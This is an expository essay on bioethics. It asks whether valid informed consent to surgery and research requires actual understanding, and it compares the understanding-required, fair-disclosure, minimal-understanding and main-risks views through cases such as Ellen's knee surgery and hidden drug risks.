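# Whether valid informed consent requires actual understanding

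## What informed consent is and where the disagreement lies

Informed consent is permission that a person gives freely, and in light of relevant information, for something that others may not do to them without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, it replaced an older medical ethos during the twentieth century, in which patients trusted doctors to know best. In research, the Nuremberg Code made voluntary consent essential in response to the cruelty of Nazi experiments. Patients now sign consent forms for operations, and volunteers sign them for drug trials. The signature is supposed to allow the surgeon or researcher to go ahead, but philosophers, research ethicists and courts disagree about whether it does when the person who signed did not understand what they had been told.

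### How consent changes what others may do

Someone who takes a colleague's mug without her permission wrongs her, even if he washes it and puts it back. Once she tells him that he may borrow it, he can take it without wronging her. Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, uses borrowing a mug to pick out a "consent-based permission", one that exists only because the owner gave it. Other things could make it all right to take the mug, such as someone's life depending on it, but ordinarily only the owner's word does. The permission is also narrow, since it lets him borrow the mug but not keep it, and it doesn't extend to anyone else in the office.

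Consent works the same way in surgery, where more is at stake. A surgeon who cuts into a patient's knee without permission commits battery, but valid consent turns wrongful battery into permissible surgery, as Millum and Bromwich (2021) describe it in *Informed Consent*. The legal theorist Hurd, in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, wrote that consent daily "turns trespasses into dinner parties, brutal batteries into football games". If a capable adult has not consented to a substantial intervention, it is normally impermissible even when her physicians recommend it and it would help her.

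Each of these exchanges involves a consent-giver, who grants permission, and a consent-receiver, the person or body that receives it and then acts. Consent serves both, as Bolinger shows by imagining a world without it, in which surgery is permissible only if the patient stably and truly wants it. In that world, Arnold asks Beth, a surgeon, for an operation that he does not strictly need but that would probably improve his life. He may be sincere, but people misjudge their own desires, and if it turns out that he did not want the operation, Beth has seriously wronged him and may owe him compensation. A conscientious surgeon might well decline. Consent lets Arnold take on that risk himself, so that Beth has not violated his rights even if he was mistaken about what he wanted.

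For that to work, Beth has to be able to tell whether she has his consent. Bolinger raises this point against theories that make consent depend on a hidden intention. A hidden misunderstanding creates much the same problem, since a surgeon cannot directly observe what a patient has understood.

The disagreement about understanding concerns consent far more than refusal. If a patient refuses a safe and useful operation because she has misunderstood a medical fact, and there is no time to correct her, present practice still forbids operating on her by force, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites philosophers who would allow force in somewhat similar cases. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, also holds that a refusal can carry moral weight under less demanding conditions than consent.

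### Valid consent and its elements

Dougherty defines valid consent as consent that releases someone from a duty. Invalid consent can involve the same form and the same signature, but it leaves the duty in place, so the act still wrongs the person who signed. Many bioethicists instead call consent valid when it is sufficiently capacitated, informed and voluntary. On that usage, badly informed consent is invalid by definition, which leaves little to argue about. Dougherty's definition leaves open what valid consent requires.

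What it takes is usually set out as a list of elements. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, give five, and suggest that there may be more consensus on them than on any other topic in the literature:

- Disclosure: the consent-receiver tells the consent-giver the relevant facts, in a form that person can be expected to follow.
- Understanding (they call it comprehension): the consent-giver actually grasps those facts.
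- Voluntariness: the consent-giver decides without coercion or similar control by others.
- Competence: the consent-giver has the general ability to make a decision of this kind.
- The act of consenting: the consent-giver grants the permission, by a signature, a word, or an arm held out for the needle.

Faden and Beauchamp argue against treating the list as a definition, on which consent is informed if and only if all five elements are present. A physician who undergoes a procedure she already knows well can give thoroughly informed consent without being told anything, so disclosure cannot be necessary for being informed. They trace the prominence of disclosure to medical convention and malpractice law. They are also stricter than the list about the final act, which they say must authorize the treatment. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders, as a child submits to a school principal's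 punishment, has not authorized it.

Faden and Beauchamp's example of Carol separates moral authorization from legal effect. Carol, who is nineteen, agrees to donate a kidney to her identical twin, Martie, who was born with only one and urgently needs a transplant after a car accident. Carol is well informed and has expected for years to face this choice, but the legal age for consenting to surgery in her state is twenty-one. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, she has autonomously authorized the operation, but her consent is ineffective under the rules. Conversely, a consent can satisfy every rule a hospital has even though the person who signed authorized nothing in any meaningful sense. Whether a consent meets the rules therefore does not by itself settle whether it was morally valid.

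Competence and understanding are easy to confuse because both concern the consent-giver's mind. Competence is a person's standing ability, while understanding is something the person achieves, or fails to achieve, with a particular disclosure. Judgments of competence determine whom it is appropriate to ask for consent at all. Jansen (2022) notes in *Two Models of Informed Consent* that someone with the capacity to decide can still fail to understand a disclosure, but someone without that capacity cannot understand it. Capacity may require the ability not only to follow information but also to appreciate it, which means roughly seeing that it applies to oneself.

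### Ellen and her knee

Jansen discusses the case of Ellen, a competent adult about to have routine knee surgery. Ellen receives an adequate disclosure and a fair opportunity to learn about the procedure, but she does not want to be informed, and she signs without reading what she has been given. Nobody has lied to her or pressured her. Jansen remarks that it might be more apt to say that Ellen has given "morally transformative consent, but not informed consent". Her signature may have given the surgeon permission even though she was not informed.

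Jansen argues that clinical care and clinical research need different models of consent. Ellen is a patient, so a conclusion about her consent may not apply to a research volunteer who behaves the same way.

Four questions about a case like this often get run together, and a good deal of confusion clears up once they are apart.

The surgeon had a duty to tell Ellen about the operation and fulfilled it. Some duties to disclose exist to help the patient decide. Dougherty argues that others exist because openness lets people hold doctors and researchers to account and builds public trust, and that these duties would remain even if the information didn't help the patient choose.

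If the surgeon had kept silent, Ellen's consent might have been invalid, but breaching a duty to disclose information does not always invalidate consent. In one of Dougherty's cases, a physician fails to tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The patient is unwilling to become sterile, but he consents and has the operation. His consent is invalid, and the physician wrongs him by operating. In another case, a political candidate breaks campaign finance rules by concealing a donation, and a neighbour who would have objected to the donor invites the candidate to dinner. The candidate has done wrong, but the invitation is still valid, so the candidate is not trespassing in the neighbour's house. Dougherty argues that the physician owed the patient the information to help him decide about the operation, while the candidate owed it to the public for reasons unrelated to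 dinner invitations.

Nothing said so far settles whether Ellen herself must understand what she was told. A person can understand without being told, like the physician-patient, or be told without understanding, like Ellen. Millum and Bromwich add that a volunteer who joins a drug trial must understand that signing the form is a way of giving consent, but the researcher has no need to explain this where everybody knows what a signature means. On what they call the standard view, by contrast, the disclosure and understanding requirements have the same content, so whatever must be disclosed must also be understood, and consent is invalid if either requirement is not met.

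Finally, is the surgeon to blame if Ellen's consent was invalid but the surgeon reasonably thought it was valid? Millum and Bromwich imagine a physician who asks to draw a patient's blood. The patient mishears, thinks she is asking about traffic on the highway, and says yes, so he has not consented to anything. But if the physician has no reason to suspect the mistake, she may be ethically permitted to insert the needle, and her false belief that he consented is an innocent one.

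Her innocence depends on the evidence she had, and it does not make his answer consent. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, retells a case of Dougherty's with the same structure. Candace asks Courtney to store some antique skis, and Courtney agrees. Neither of them knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney is unwilling to store anything that a dictator owned. Candace is blameless, but that does not show that Courtney's consent was valid. Bolinger observes that, on most accounts, a person whose mistake is fully excused has still committed a wrong and has a duty to compensate for it.

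*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (Miller and Wertheimer, 2011) proposes that fair treatment can make proceeding permissible, not just excusable. As Bolinger summarizes the account, a consent-receiver is morally permitted to go ahead if they have treated the other party fairly and are responding reasonably to what they reasonably believe is an expression of consent.

### Two kinds of understanding and four views

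"Understanding" is too broad to be useful without Dougherty's distinction between description understanding and context understanding. Description understanding means grasping the basic nature of the act one is permitting. Ellen has it if she knows that a surgeon is going to operate on her knee. Context understanding means grasping the act's purpose, risks and benefits, and similar information about the alternatives. For Ellen, that includes what the operation is meant to fix, what could go wrong and how likely it is, and what would happen if she tried something else or did nothing. The pages she did not read presumably contained all of this information.

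Nearly everyone accepts that some understanding is necessary, and the real argument is over how much of the context has to be in the consent-giver's head. Four views give different answers:

- On the understanding-required view, which Faden and Beauchamp defend, valid consent needs substantial understanding of the act, its risks and its alternatives, so Ellen's consent to the surgery is invalid.
- On the fair-disclosure view, which Miller and Wertheimer defend, consent is valid if the consent-receiver obtained it fairly and with adequate disclosure, even where understanding is poor, so Ellen's consent is valid.
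- On the minimal-understanding view, which Millum and Bromwich defend, Ellen need understand only that she is consenting, how to consent or refuse, and to what, so her consent is valid provided she knows that she is letting a surgeon operate on her knee.
- On the main-risks view, which Dougherty defends, she must also grasp the major risks, benefits and alternatives, though not everything the surgeon should disclose, so her consent is valid only if she already has a rough idea of these from somewhere else.

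Two of these verdicts need qualifying. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could, in uncommon situations, autonomously authorize a physician to make all her treatment decisions. If Ellen's signature did that, and she understood that it did, she may have validly consented to letting the surgeon decide, even though she knew little about the surgery.

The verdict about the main risks is the least certain of the four. Dougherty agrees that people can validly consent while choosing to remain ignorant of some disclosed facts, as they do when they tick a box to accept terms and conditions they have not read. But he thinks nobody can waive knowledge of certain facts, such as the existence and rough size of the main risks and the existence of other options. He bases this limit on a case in which the person had no chance to learn these facts. Ellen had every chance to learn them, so it is not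 obvious that the limit applies to her.

The fair-disclosure and minimal-understanding views agree about Ellen but differ on the patient who thought he was discussing the traffic. On the minimal-understanding view, he did not consent to the needle, even if the physician reasonably believed he had. On Miller and Wertheimer's account, the physician can have permission to proceed anyway because she dealt with him fairly and reasonably believed he had consented.

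The choice between the four views matters in practice. Millum and Bromwich point out that many research participants, including competent and well-educated ones, fail simple tests of what they were told. A strict requirement of understanding would make much of their consent invalid.

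## The view that consent requires substantial understanding

The orthodox position is that consent requires substantial understanding. On this view, Ellen's signature would not normally permit the surgeon to operate. Millum and Bromwich, who reject the view, say that most scholars who have analysed informed consent defend some variant of it. *Consent as a compositional act* (2024), an article on keeping and using research data, still treats the closely related account of the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress as a reference point.

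### Consent as autonomous authorization

Faden and Beauchamp's case for the view has three premises. The first is that consent makes an act permissible because the person consenting authorizes it. The second is that an authorization has this effect only if it is given autonomously. The third is that to act autonomously, a person must intend what they are doing, substantially understand it, and be substantially free of control by others. If all three are true, someone who consents without substantial understanding has not released anyone from a duty.

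For Faden and Beauchamp, a patient who authorizes an operation does more than go along with a plan. She uses her right over her own body to give the surgeon a right to operate, and she accepts some responsibility for the consequences, as long as the surgeon isn't negligent. She has to understand that she is doing both, but she doesn't need to have helped choose the operation. The physician and legal scholar Jay Katz held that consent involves doctor and patient deciding together. Faden and Beauchamp reply that it doesn't matter who makes a proposal, so long as the patient autonomously authorizes it.

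Doctors have often thought of consent differently. In 1982 a Harris survey asked American physicians what "informed consent" meant to them, and only 26 percent mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most seemed to think it meant explaining the patient's condition and the recommended treatment. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent: II. Meaning and Elements*, object that on this conception a patient who hears the explanation and says nothing could count as having consented. Among members of the public surveyed, 21 percent said they had no understanding of the term.

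The second premise is the most open to doubt. Faden and Beauchamp call their account of autonomous authorization a purely logical analysis, meaning that it defines what such an authorization is. The claim that nothing less will release a surgeon from the duty not to cut is a further, moral one. The best support for it is that respect for autonomy is what makes consent necessary. Beauchamp (2017) restates this as the core of the position in *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent*, a response to an article that listed seven functions of consent, including transparency and trust. He accepts that consent helps to maintain public trust, which scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study damaged, but he gives autonomy the highest priority.

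Some would justify informed consent on grounds other than autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists autonomy as one of seven main arguments for requiring informed consent, alongside protection, self-ownership and others, and these arguments do not all support requiring the same amount of understanding. For instance, if consent matters because people own themselves, permission given in ignorance might still be valid, much as someone can give away a painting without knowing what it is worth.

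The word "autonomy" is also ambiguous. *Organoid biobanking, autonomy and the limits of consent* (2022) argues that respecting autonomy requires more than obtaining valid consent. It draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who distinguished autonomy as a set of rights over oneself from autonomy as the achievement of self-government. A person can exercise a right over herself while knowing very little, but governing herself clearly takes understanding. A defender still has to explain why giving permission must involve autonomy in the second sense. The natural answer is that a right to decide is of little use to someone who doesn't understand what she is deciding.

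That answer leads to the third premise, that autonomous action requires understanding as well as intention. Intention itself requires a little understanding, since the patient who thought he was answering a question about traffic did not intend to permit a blood draw. But the man whose physician never told him that prostate surgery would make him sterile fully intended to have the operation, so a separate condition of understanding is needed to explain why his decision was not autonomous.

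### What "substantial" means

No one, including the surgeon, understands everything about an operation. Beauchamp and Faden therefore reject "full disclosure and complete understanding" as a standard, because it would make consent impossible to obtain. They also reject a signed form as the standard, because consent would then be so easy to obtain that it would lose its moral significance. On their account, a patient has to understand the material information. Material risks are the ones a reasonable patient needs to understand to decide among the alternatives.

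Millum and Bromwich similarly interpret the research codes that require "adequate" understanding. A volunteer could meet that requirement by understanding the approximate size and likelihood of the most common and most serious harms. If a reasonable patient would weigh the risk of blood clots after knee surgery, Ellen would have to know that clots happen and can be dangerous, but she wouldn't have to recite how often they occur.

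This leaves the threshold vague. *Informed Consent Requires Understanding: Complete Disclosure Is Not Enough* (2019), a commentary, extends the question of minimum thresholds for comprehension from research to ordinary clinical care. But vagueness alone is not a strong objection. Competence also comes in degrees, and hospitals still have to draw a line between patients who can decide for themselves and those who cannot.

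The standard also doesn't specify where the understanding must come from, so a physician who already understands the procedure she is about to undergo can consent without disclosure. Most patients have no other way of getting the facts, so in practice disclosure is nearly always needed. Dougherty points out that people who hold this view can still accept that surgeons have duties to disclose. If a careless surgeon tells a patient nothing, but the patient already knows everything the surgeon should have disclosed, the surgeon has done something wrong and the patient's consent is still valid.

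### Two senses of informed consent

Faden and Beauchamp think much of the confusion about informed consent comes from using the term in two senses. In the first sense, an informed consent is an autonomous authorization. In the second, it is a consent that satisfies an institution's rules, whatever they are. Carol, the nineteen-year-old kidney donor, gave an autonomous authorization that did not satisfy the institution's rules.

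Consent can also be legally valid when the patient understood nothing. Faden and Beauchamp cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counts as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the disclosure, even if the patient did not. The consent can count even if nobody informed the patient, provided that a reasonable person would have agreed after being informed.

There are practical reasons for rules like this. An institution can check what a doctor said much more easily than it can check what a patient took in, and a court needs some workable way of assigning responsibility for an injury. Katz thought that the courts had nevertheless made informed consent a "cruel hoax", by reducing it to a duty to warn. Faden and Beauchamp are more patient with the rules, but they insist on judging them by how well they serve autonomous authorization. Other things being equal,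 one set of rules is better than another if it does three things:

- it produces more autonomous authorizations;
- it turns away fewer people who have autonomously authorized the treatment;
- it lets through fewer people who have not.

Policymakers may also consider what they can fairly ask of doctors, how much time explanations take from other patients, and how a requirement would affect research. Faden and Beauchamp allow the rules to depart from the ideal for these reasons, but they put the burden of proof on whoever wants the departure.

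The distinction helps defenders of the understanding-required view answer the easy objection that hospitals accept poorly understood consent every day without being shut down. Defenders can reply that the hospitals are following defensible rules. But if only an autonomous authorization releases the surgeon from the duty not to cut, they must also accept that a patient who signed without understanding has been wronged, even when everyone followed the rules and nobody is to blame.

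### Consent as communication

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill start from the interaction between two people, whereas Faden and Beauchamp start from the quality of one person's decision. People normally expect, and are entitled to expect, that others will not cut them open or inject them. On Manson and O'Neill's account, consent waives such an expectation. The waiver relies on effective communication, in which the person receives accessible and relevant information.

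Dougherty reads them as requiring a meeting of minds, in which the consent-giver understands what the consent-receiver must disclose about the act, its purpose, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. On this reading, disclosure and understanding are both necessary and cover the same facts. This is closer to what Millum and Bromwich call the standard view than Faden and Beauchamp's own account is, since Faden and Beauchamp don't make disclosure a condition. The two routes are compatible, and *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (2023) combines them, describing consent as an autonomous authorization that waives ethical requirements in limited ways.

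The need for communication naturally explains some failures of consent. If a researcher explains a study in English to someone who she knows speaks only Spanish, she communicates nothing, even if her explanation is complete. It is less clear that communication requires the patient to understand the risks. Suppose Ellen knows that she is letting a surgeon operate on her knee, and the surgeon knows that she is letting him. She has communicated her permission, even if she has no idea what could go wrong. *Advance research directives* (2021) describes one theory of consent, which treats it as a communicative transaction, as a way to separate valid consent from how much the patient understands. To show that consent requires understanding the risks, a defender has to add that the surgeon's account of them is part of the same exchange and must also be communicated successfully.

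In a passage that Millum and Bromwich quote, the health-law scholar Alexander Capron argues that comprehension is plainly essential to consent, "for the act of disclosure would otherwise be pointless". Surgeons tell patients about risks so that patients can take them into account, and a patient can't take into account a risk she hasn't understood.

Capron is right about what disclosure is for, but his conclusion doesn't follow. An airline safety briefing has a point even on a flight where nobody listens, because it gives passengers a chance to learn where the exits are. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan agrees that disclosure in research aims at comprehension but denies that it has to succeed. Capron's remark gives researchers a reason to explain things well and to stop using forms they know people can't follow, but it doesn't show that consent is invalid whenever someone fails to understand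 a good explanation.

### Which facts a person must understand

Millum and Bromwich find two accounts in the research ethics literature of which facts a participant must understand to give valid consent. The interests account, which they attribute to David Wendler and Christine Grady, requires understanding all the facts about the research that are relevant to the participant's interests. The inducements account requires understanding all the facts that the participant would consider relevant to the decision. They attribute a version of this account to Faden and Beauchamp, who add that researcher and participant must share an understanding of what the participant is authorizing.

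The two accounts usually pick out the same facts. A serious side effect bears on a volunteer's health, and most volunteers would want to know about it. But *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum, 2013) describes a volunteer who, since his partner's affair, has vowed never to support the projects of adulterers. Whether the researcher has committed adultery might determine whether he enrols, although it has nothing to do with his health. Conversely, a side effect might threaten someone's health without affecting his decision. Which account is stricter therefore depends on the person, and if interests are wholly subjective, the two may coincide.

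Both accounts also provide a standard for what researchers should disclose. Because disclosure serves understanding, a researcher first works out what the volunteer needs to understand and then tells him that.

### A hidden risk and an unknown one

Bromwich and Millum devised two cases to argue against this link. A researcher asks a volunteer to take an experimental drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first case, nobody has discovered C or D. The researcher tells the volunteer about A and B and adds that there may be unknown risks. The volunteer fully understands what he is told and agrees to take the drug.

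In the second case, the researcher knows about C and keeps it to herself. She tells the volunteer about A and B and says there may be unknown risks, exactly as before. He understands her completely and agrees.

The volunteer's consent seems valid when C is unknown and invalid when the researcher hides it. In both cases he is competent, nobody threatens him, he understands the same facts about the drug, and a risk goes unmentioned, so none of these can explain the difference. The cases differ only in whether the researcher knows about the risk she doesn't mention. Bromwich and Millum conclude that hiding the risk invalidates the consent because it gives her illegitimate control over his decision.

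A case much like the hidden-risk one occurred in 1963 at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, where researchers injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients to see how fast a weakened body would reject them. The physician who obtained consent for most of the injections described them as a skin test for immunity and said that a lump would form and then disappear, but he did not mention cancer. The researchers believed that the cells were harmless and that the word "cancer" would only frighten people, which is good evidence that patients might have refused if they had heard it.

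Dougherty compares two researchers who each give a patient a radium enema. One, in 1900, discloses every danger known at the time, while the other, in 2000, conceals the radioactivity. Only the patient in 2000 can complain that the researcher's failure to inform him invalidated his consent.

The interests and inducements accounts have trouble distinguishing these cases. Suppose C is a raised risk of stroke. A stroke would be just as bad for the volunteer, and he would care about it just as much, whether or not anyone has discovered the risk. Taken literally, both accounts make his consent invalid in both cases. Requiring only "substantial" understanding doesn't help, because the missing fact is equally important in each case.

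### What a defender can say

The boldest reply is to accept that both consents are invalid and excuse the researcher who didn't know. The case of Courtney and Stalin's skis offers a precedent, since her friend's innocence did not settle whether her consent was valid. But if undiscovered facts invalidated consent, nobody could validly consent to a trial of a new tuberculosis drug, because researchers run such trials when they don't know whether the drug works or what it will do. The volunteer is also better placed than Courtney was, because the researcher has warned him that there may be risks nobody knows about.

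A more modest reply limits what the volunteer must understand to facts that the researcher knows and has reason to think relevant. This gives the right verdict on both cases. Millum and Bromwich object that it abandons the reason for requiring understanding, which was to let the volunteer protect his interests or act on his own values. He is no better able to do either when the researcher knows only about A and B, so the limits of her knowledge are no reason to limit what he must understand. They argue that whether he knows what he is agreeing to depends on his mind and on the drug, not on what she knows.

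The defender might instead appeal to the principle that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do ("ought implies can"). The volunteer must then understand everything relevant that he is able to understand. If nobody has discovered C, he can't learn about it, so his ignorance doesn't invalidate his consent. If the researcher is hiding C, he could learn about it if she told him, so his ignorance does invalidate his consent.

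Millum and Bromwich respond with a small change to the unknown-risk case. The researcher still doesn't know about C, but an acquaintance of the volunteer has just read an unpublished study that reports it. The acquaintance could tell the volunteer, so he can now know about C. On the repaired account, his consent has become invalid because his acquaintance read the study, and the researcher ought to have disclosed a risk she had no way to discover. Neither conclusion is believable. The defender could say that only facts the researcher could pass on should count, but that brings back the limit on her knowledge that nobody could explain.

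The principle also doesn't apply here. It limits what people are obliged to do, and the volunteer has no obligation to understand the drug. Understanding is supposed to be a condition of valid consent, and such conditions usually still hold when someone can't meet them. Dougherty notes that a young child may lack the capacity to consent to a procedure even though nobody can improve that capacity. We don't treat the child's consent as valid because she understood as much as she could.

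Faden and Beauchamp can give a better reply, because their conditions for autonomous action include substantial freedom from control as well as substantial understanding. A researcher who hides a health risk from a volunteer is manipulating him, so they can say that the consent is invalid because the volunteer was controlled. They needn't claim that the two volunteers differ in understanding. Bromwich and Millum concede in a footnote that their explanation is consistent with treating consent as autonomous authorization. They deny only that what a person must understand has to match what the researcher must disclose.

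A defender could also question whether the two volunteers understand the same things. They understand the same facts about the drug, and both presumably believe they have been told about all the serious risks their researcher knows of. The one whose researcher is hiding C is wrong about that. Millum and Bromwich rely on this kind of inference themselves when they discuss lumbar punctures, which cause headaches in up to a third of patients. If a clinician doesn't mention the headaches, people will assume there is no such risk. So the deceived volunteer misunderstands his situation, even though he has understood every word. This gives understanding some role in explaining the case, but he misunderstands only because the researcher deceived him, so the case is weak support for an independent requirement of understanding.

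The cases therefore refute the claim that the volunteer must understand everything the researcher must disclose, at least when the argument for it rests on the volunteer's interests or reasons. They don't settle whether he needs substantial understanding of anything. To test that, we need a case in which someone doesn't know an important fact and nobody has manipulated him.

Bromwich and Millum describe a case that is awkward for their own view. A researcher doesn't know about risk D, although the medical literature has reported it widely and most of her colleagues know about it. She tells a volunteer everything she does know. They say that she has failed in a professional duty to keep up with her field, but that the volunteer's consent may still be valid because her ignorance gave her no control over him. This verdict is much harder to be confident about than the original pair. The volunteer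 doesn't know about a serious, well-known risk that he could reasonably expect her to have learned about. However, her negligence may be what makes the case seem wrong.

Dougherty gives an example without negligence, in which a medic can pull a trapped refugee out of rubble at a 50 percent risk of paralysis. There are other options, but the two share no language, and gestures can't convey the risk or the alternatives. The refugee understands only that the medic proposes to move him, and gives a thumbs-up. This doesn't seem to be enough for valid consent, even though nobody has hidden anything. The medic may have to act anyway, in the refugee's best interests, but he can't justify it by saying that the refugee agreed.

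Dougherty's explanation is that if someone knows that a person is too poorly placed to make a choice, they can't appeal to that choice to justify what they do to him. This provides a reason for the consent-receiver's knowledge to matter, which the interests and inducements accounts could not provide. The medic knows that the refugee is unaware of the paralysis, and the researcher who hides C knows that her volunteer doesn't know about C. The researcher who has never heard of C has no such knowledge, so she can rely on what her volunteer said. However, the principle covers only major risks, major benefits and the existence of alternatives, which leaves out much that bears on a person's interests or might sway his decision.

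## The view that fair disclosure is enough

On the fair-disclosure view, a researcher who explains a trial clearly and answers every question may be able to enrol volunteers even if they have misunderstood it. Sreenivasan argued for this in *The Lancet* in 2003, and Miller and Wertheimer later developed a general account of consent with a similar conclusion. Both arguments address the therapeutic misconception, a research participant's mistaken belief that a study is designed around their own treatment. People who believe this tend to overestimate the study's benefits and underestimate its risks.

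### Understanding as an aspiration

Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, argues that the standard view treats an ethical aspiration as a minimum ethical standard, makes investigators entirely responsible for whether participants understand, and would stop many otherwise ethical studies.

*Understanding, interests and informed consent* (Bromwich, 2014) describes a view on which researchers have a duty to disclose and a separate duty to obtain voluntary consent. Its proponent suspects that people have merged these duties into a single requirement that volunteers understand whatever researchers must tell them. On this view, volunteers' understanding of what they are told is an aspiration.

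The Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics from the late 1970s, makes investigators responsible for ascertaining that the subject has understood. Supporters of the disclosure view can object to this responsibility because investigators have much less control over whether a competent adult reads the form than over how clearly they write it and how long they stay to answer questions.

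Sreenivasan's main objection to requiring comprehension is that many studies would have to stop. The therapeutic misconception is so common that, if it invalidates consent, a great deal of valuable research is proceeding without valid consent. He says the justification for stopping this research to enforce a comprehension requirement "had better be pretty impressive".

The loss of valuable research can't by itself show that the consent is valid. If researchers took biopsies from people who had never agreed to them, the value of the results wouldn't count as permission. So he needs to show that requiring understanding serves no purpose in at least some of the trials it would stop. He considers a natural justification for the requirement: understanding lets participants protect their own interests, which is hard to do if they misjudge a trial's risks and benefits.

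He replies that some trials already protect the participant's interests. An ethics committee has approved the trial, it complies with the regulations, and it is past Phase I, the earliest stage of testing in people. Its likely benefits to the participant also outweigh its risks to her, without counting any benefit to future patients. If a competent woman freely joins such a trial after a proper disclosure but misjudges the balance of risks and benefits, he calls her consent "perfectly valid", because the trial is good for her whether or not she understands why.

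As Millum and Bromwich point out, he concedes that the act of consenting arguably entails "a bare minimum of comprehension". In the trials he has in mind, a participant must know what it means to consent and have a basic idea of what she will undergo, such as injections. The patient who thought he was answering a question about traffic would not meet this minimum.

Even for these trials, the argument only covers ignorance about medical risks and benefits. An ethics committee can judge on a volunteer's behalf whether a product is likely to help her, but it can't judge whether she would accept one made from pigs. A Muslim volunteer who missed that detail might benefit medically from a trial she would have refused to join had she known.

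### Whether any trials qualify

Bromwich argues that no trial fits his description. She starts with the most promising candidate, a randomized trial that compares two established treatments when doctors sincerely disagree about which is better. In ordinary care, the treatment a patient gets would depend on which doctor she saw, while in the trial it is assigned at random. The trial looks no worse for the patient than ordinary care.

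Researchers nearly always need data that ordinary care doesn't produce, so they add blood draws, scans, biopsies or lumbar punctures. These procedures carry risks and do nothing for the patient. Most trials, including late-stage ones, therefore expose participants to more risk than standard care would, without improving their prospect of benefit.

A few studies add no procedures, such as hospital projects to improve the quality of care and research that only records how patients fare. Bromwich accepts that these studies can be good for participants, but she says that they can't have the therapeutic misconception, because they are right to think that their care is aimed at their wellbeing. So participants' interests aren't already protected if a trial adds risk, and if it adds none, they haven't made the mistake that Sreenivasan wanted to excuse.

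He can't avoid this problem by extending the argument to all low-risk research. An extra blood draw is a small risk, but the participant takes it for other people's benefit. Her own interests therefore no longer make her understanding unnecessary, and without it she is poorly placed to decide whether she minds.

This is a strong reply to anyone who hoped to use his argument to defend large amounts of research. But "empty" goes too far, because the calculation assumes that the patient could get an equally good treatment without joining the trial. If nothing outside the trial works for her condition, a promising drug might be worth one or two biopsies.

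A participant can also be right that a trial is good for her but wrong about how it works. Suppose a trial of two equally good drugs adds no procedures, and she thinks her doctor chose her drug when a computer chose it at random. She has mistaken research for personal care, though the mistake leaves her no worse off. One could decline to call this the therapeutic misconception, but on the standard view she has still failed to understand something she should have been told. Miller and Wertheimer's best-known example is a trial much like this one.

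### Ignorant consent and ignorant refusal

Sreenivasan also entertains the more radical idea that if reliable independent judges find that a trial's benefits to the participant outweigh its risks, an ignorant decision to join should be treated no differently from an ignorant decision not to join. Researchers accept a refusal from someone who has misunderstood the trial, so on this view they should accept her consent too.

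Bromwich answers that consent has to remove a duty, while refusal leaves it in place. A competent adult has a right over her own body, and other people have a duty not to intrude on it without permission. If she refuses a biopsy because she has misunderstood it, she may miss out on something useful, but nobody has touched her or violated her rights. If she agrees to the biopsy in ignorance and her agreement fails to remove the duty, the doctor who goes ahead wrongs her.

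Because of the asymmetry, the inference from refusal to consent fails, but this doesn't settle how much a person must understand. Sreenivasan would say that the ignorant volunteer's agreement did remove the duty, so the biopsy was not an intrusion without consent. To show otherwise, Bromwich needs a separate reason to think that ignorance prevents consent from removing the duty. Her reason is that if a participant has no understanding of what she is permitting, it is unclear how she has changed what the researcher may do.

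That is a good reason to require people to understand the act itself, but it doesn't obviously extend to the risks. She observes that a sale still transfers ownership of a laptop even if the seller doesn't understand what the buyer plans to do with it or whether the sale is a good deal for the seller.

### The fair transaction model

Miller and Wertheimer take dealings between two parties as their model for all consent to research. What makes consent effective, on their account, is that the circumstances in which one party gave it and the other received it were fair to both. The quality of the consent-giver's decision matters only as part of that. They object to autonomous authorization, the account that Faden and Beauchamp defend, on four grounds:

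- It doesn't let the risks and benefits of a study affect what valid consent to it requires.
- It works against participants. People with less than substantial understanding can't consent to a study, even when joining would probably suit their preferences and benefit them, or at least be unlikely to harm them.
- It is unfair to investigators, who don't get fair notice of when they can treat someone's consent as valid and enrol them.
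- It threatens the reasonable limits on how much investigators must do to make sure that participants understand.

The complaint on behalf of participants is the most important, because it uses respect, the usual argument for the orthodox view, against that view. PRIM&R, an American organization for people who work in research ethics, retells the example behind this complaint in a tribute to Wertheimer. Researchers are comparing two standard treatments for depression with similar expected risks and benefits. They explain clearly that they will assign the treatments at random, but some participants still believe that the doctor will pick whichever is best for them.

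Miller and Wertheimer accept that these participants' consent is less than autonomous, but they think rejecting it would be disrespectful. The participants chose to join after receiving adequate information, and joining is a reasonable choice for someone in their position. Turning them away would overrule that choice because of a mistake that was unlikely to hurt them.

Their conclusion changes if the trial compares an experimental antidepressant with a placebo. A participant who thinks that the doctor is choosing her treatment may not realize that she could receive no active treatment. They say that this misconception does invalidate consent, so even they do not think disclosure is always enough. They want investigators to be reasonably confident that people have understood adequately before enrolling them, but consider it unreasonable to demand "exacting scrutiny of consent to low-risk,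 life-saving treatment".

The placebo case is harder to fit into their theory than the depression case. If fair disclosure makes consent valid, it is unclear why a participant's private mistake should invalidate hers. One answer is that fairness requires more checking when a mistake could have worse consequences. An investigator who explains a placebo trial once and collects the signatures hasn't been fair to participants, given how often people misunderstand random assignment. But if she had tested a participant who gave all the right answers, she could go ahead, even if the participant privately believed something else. This reading fits Bolinger's summary of the account, which says that the consent-receiver needs only to deal fairly and have a reasonable belief.

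The other answer is that participants in risky trials must actually understand the main disadvantages. PRIM&R's account of the placebo case fits this answer better, since on that account the consent is invalid because of what the participants fail to appreciate. But then the model again requires actual understanding in the trials where people worry about it most, and it begins to resemble the main-risks view.

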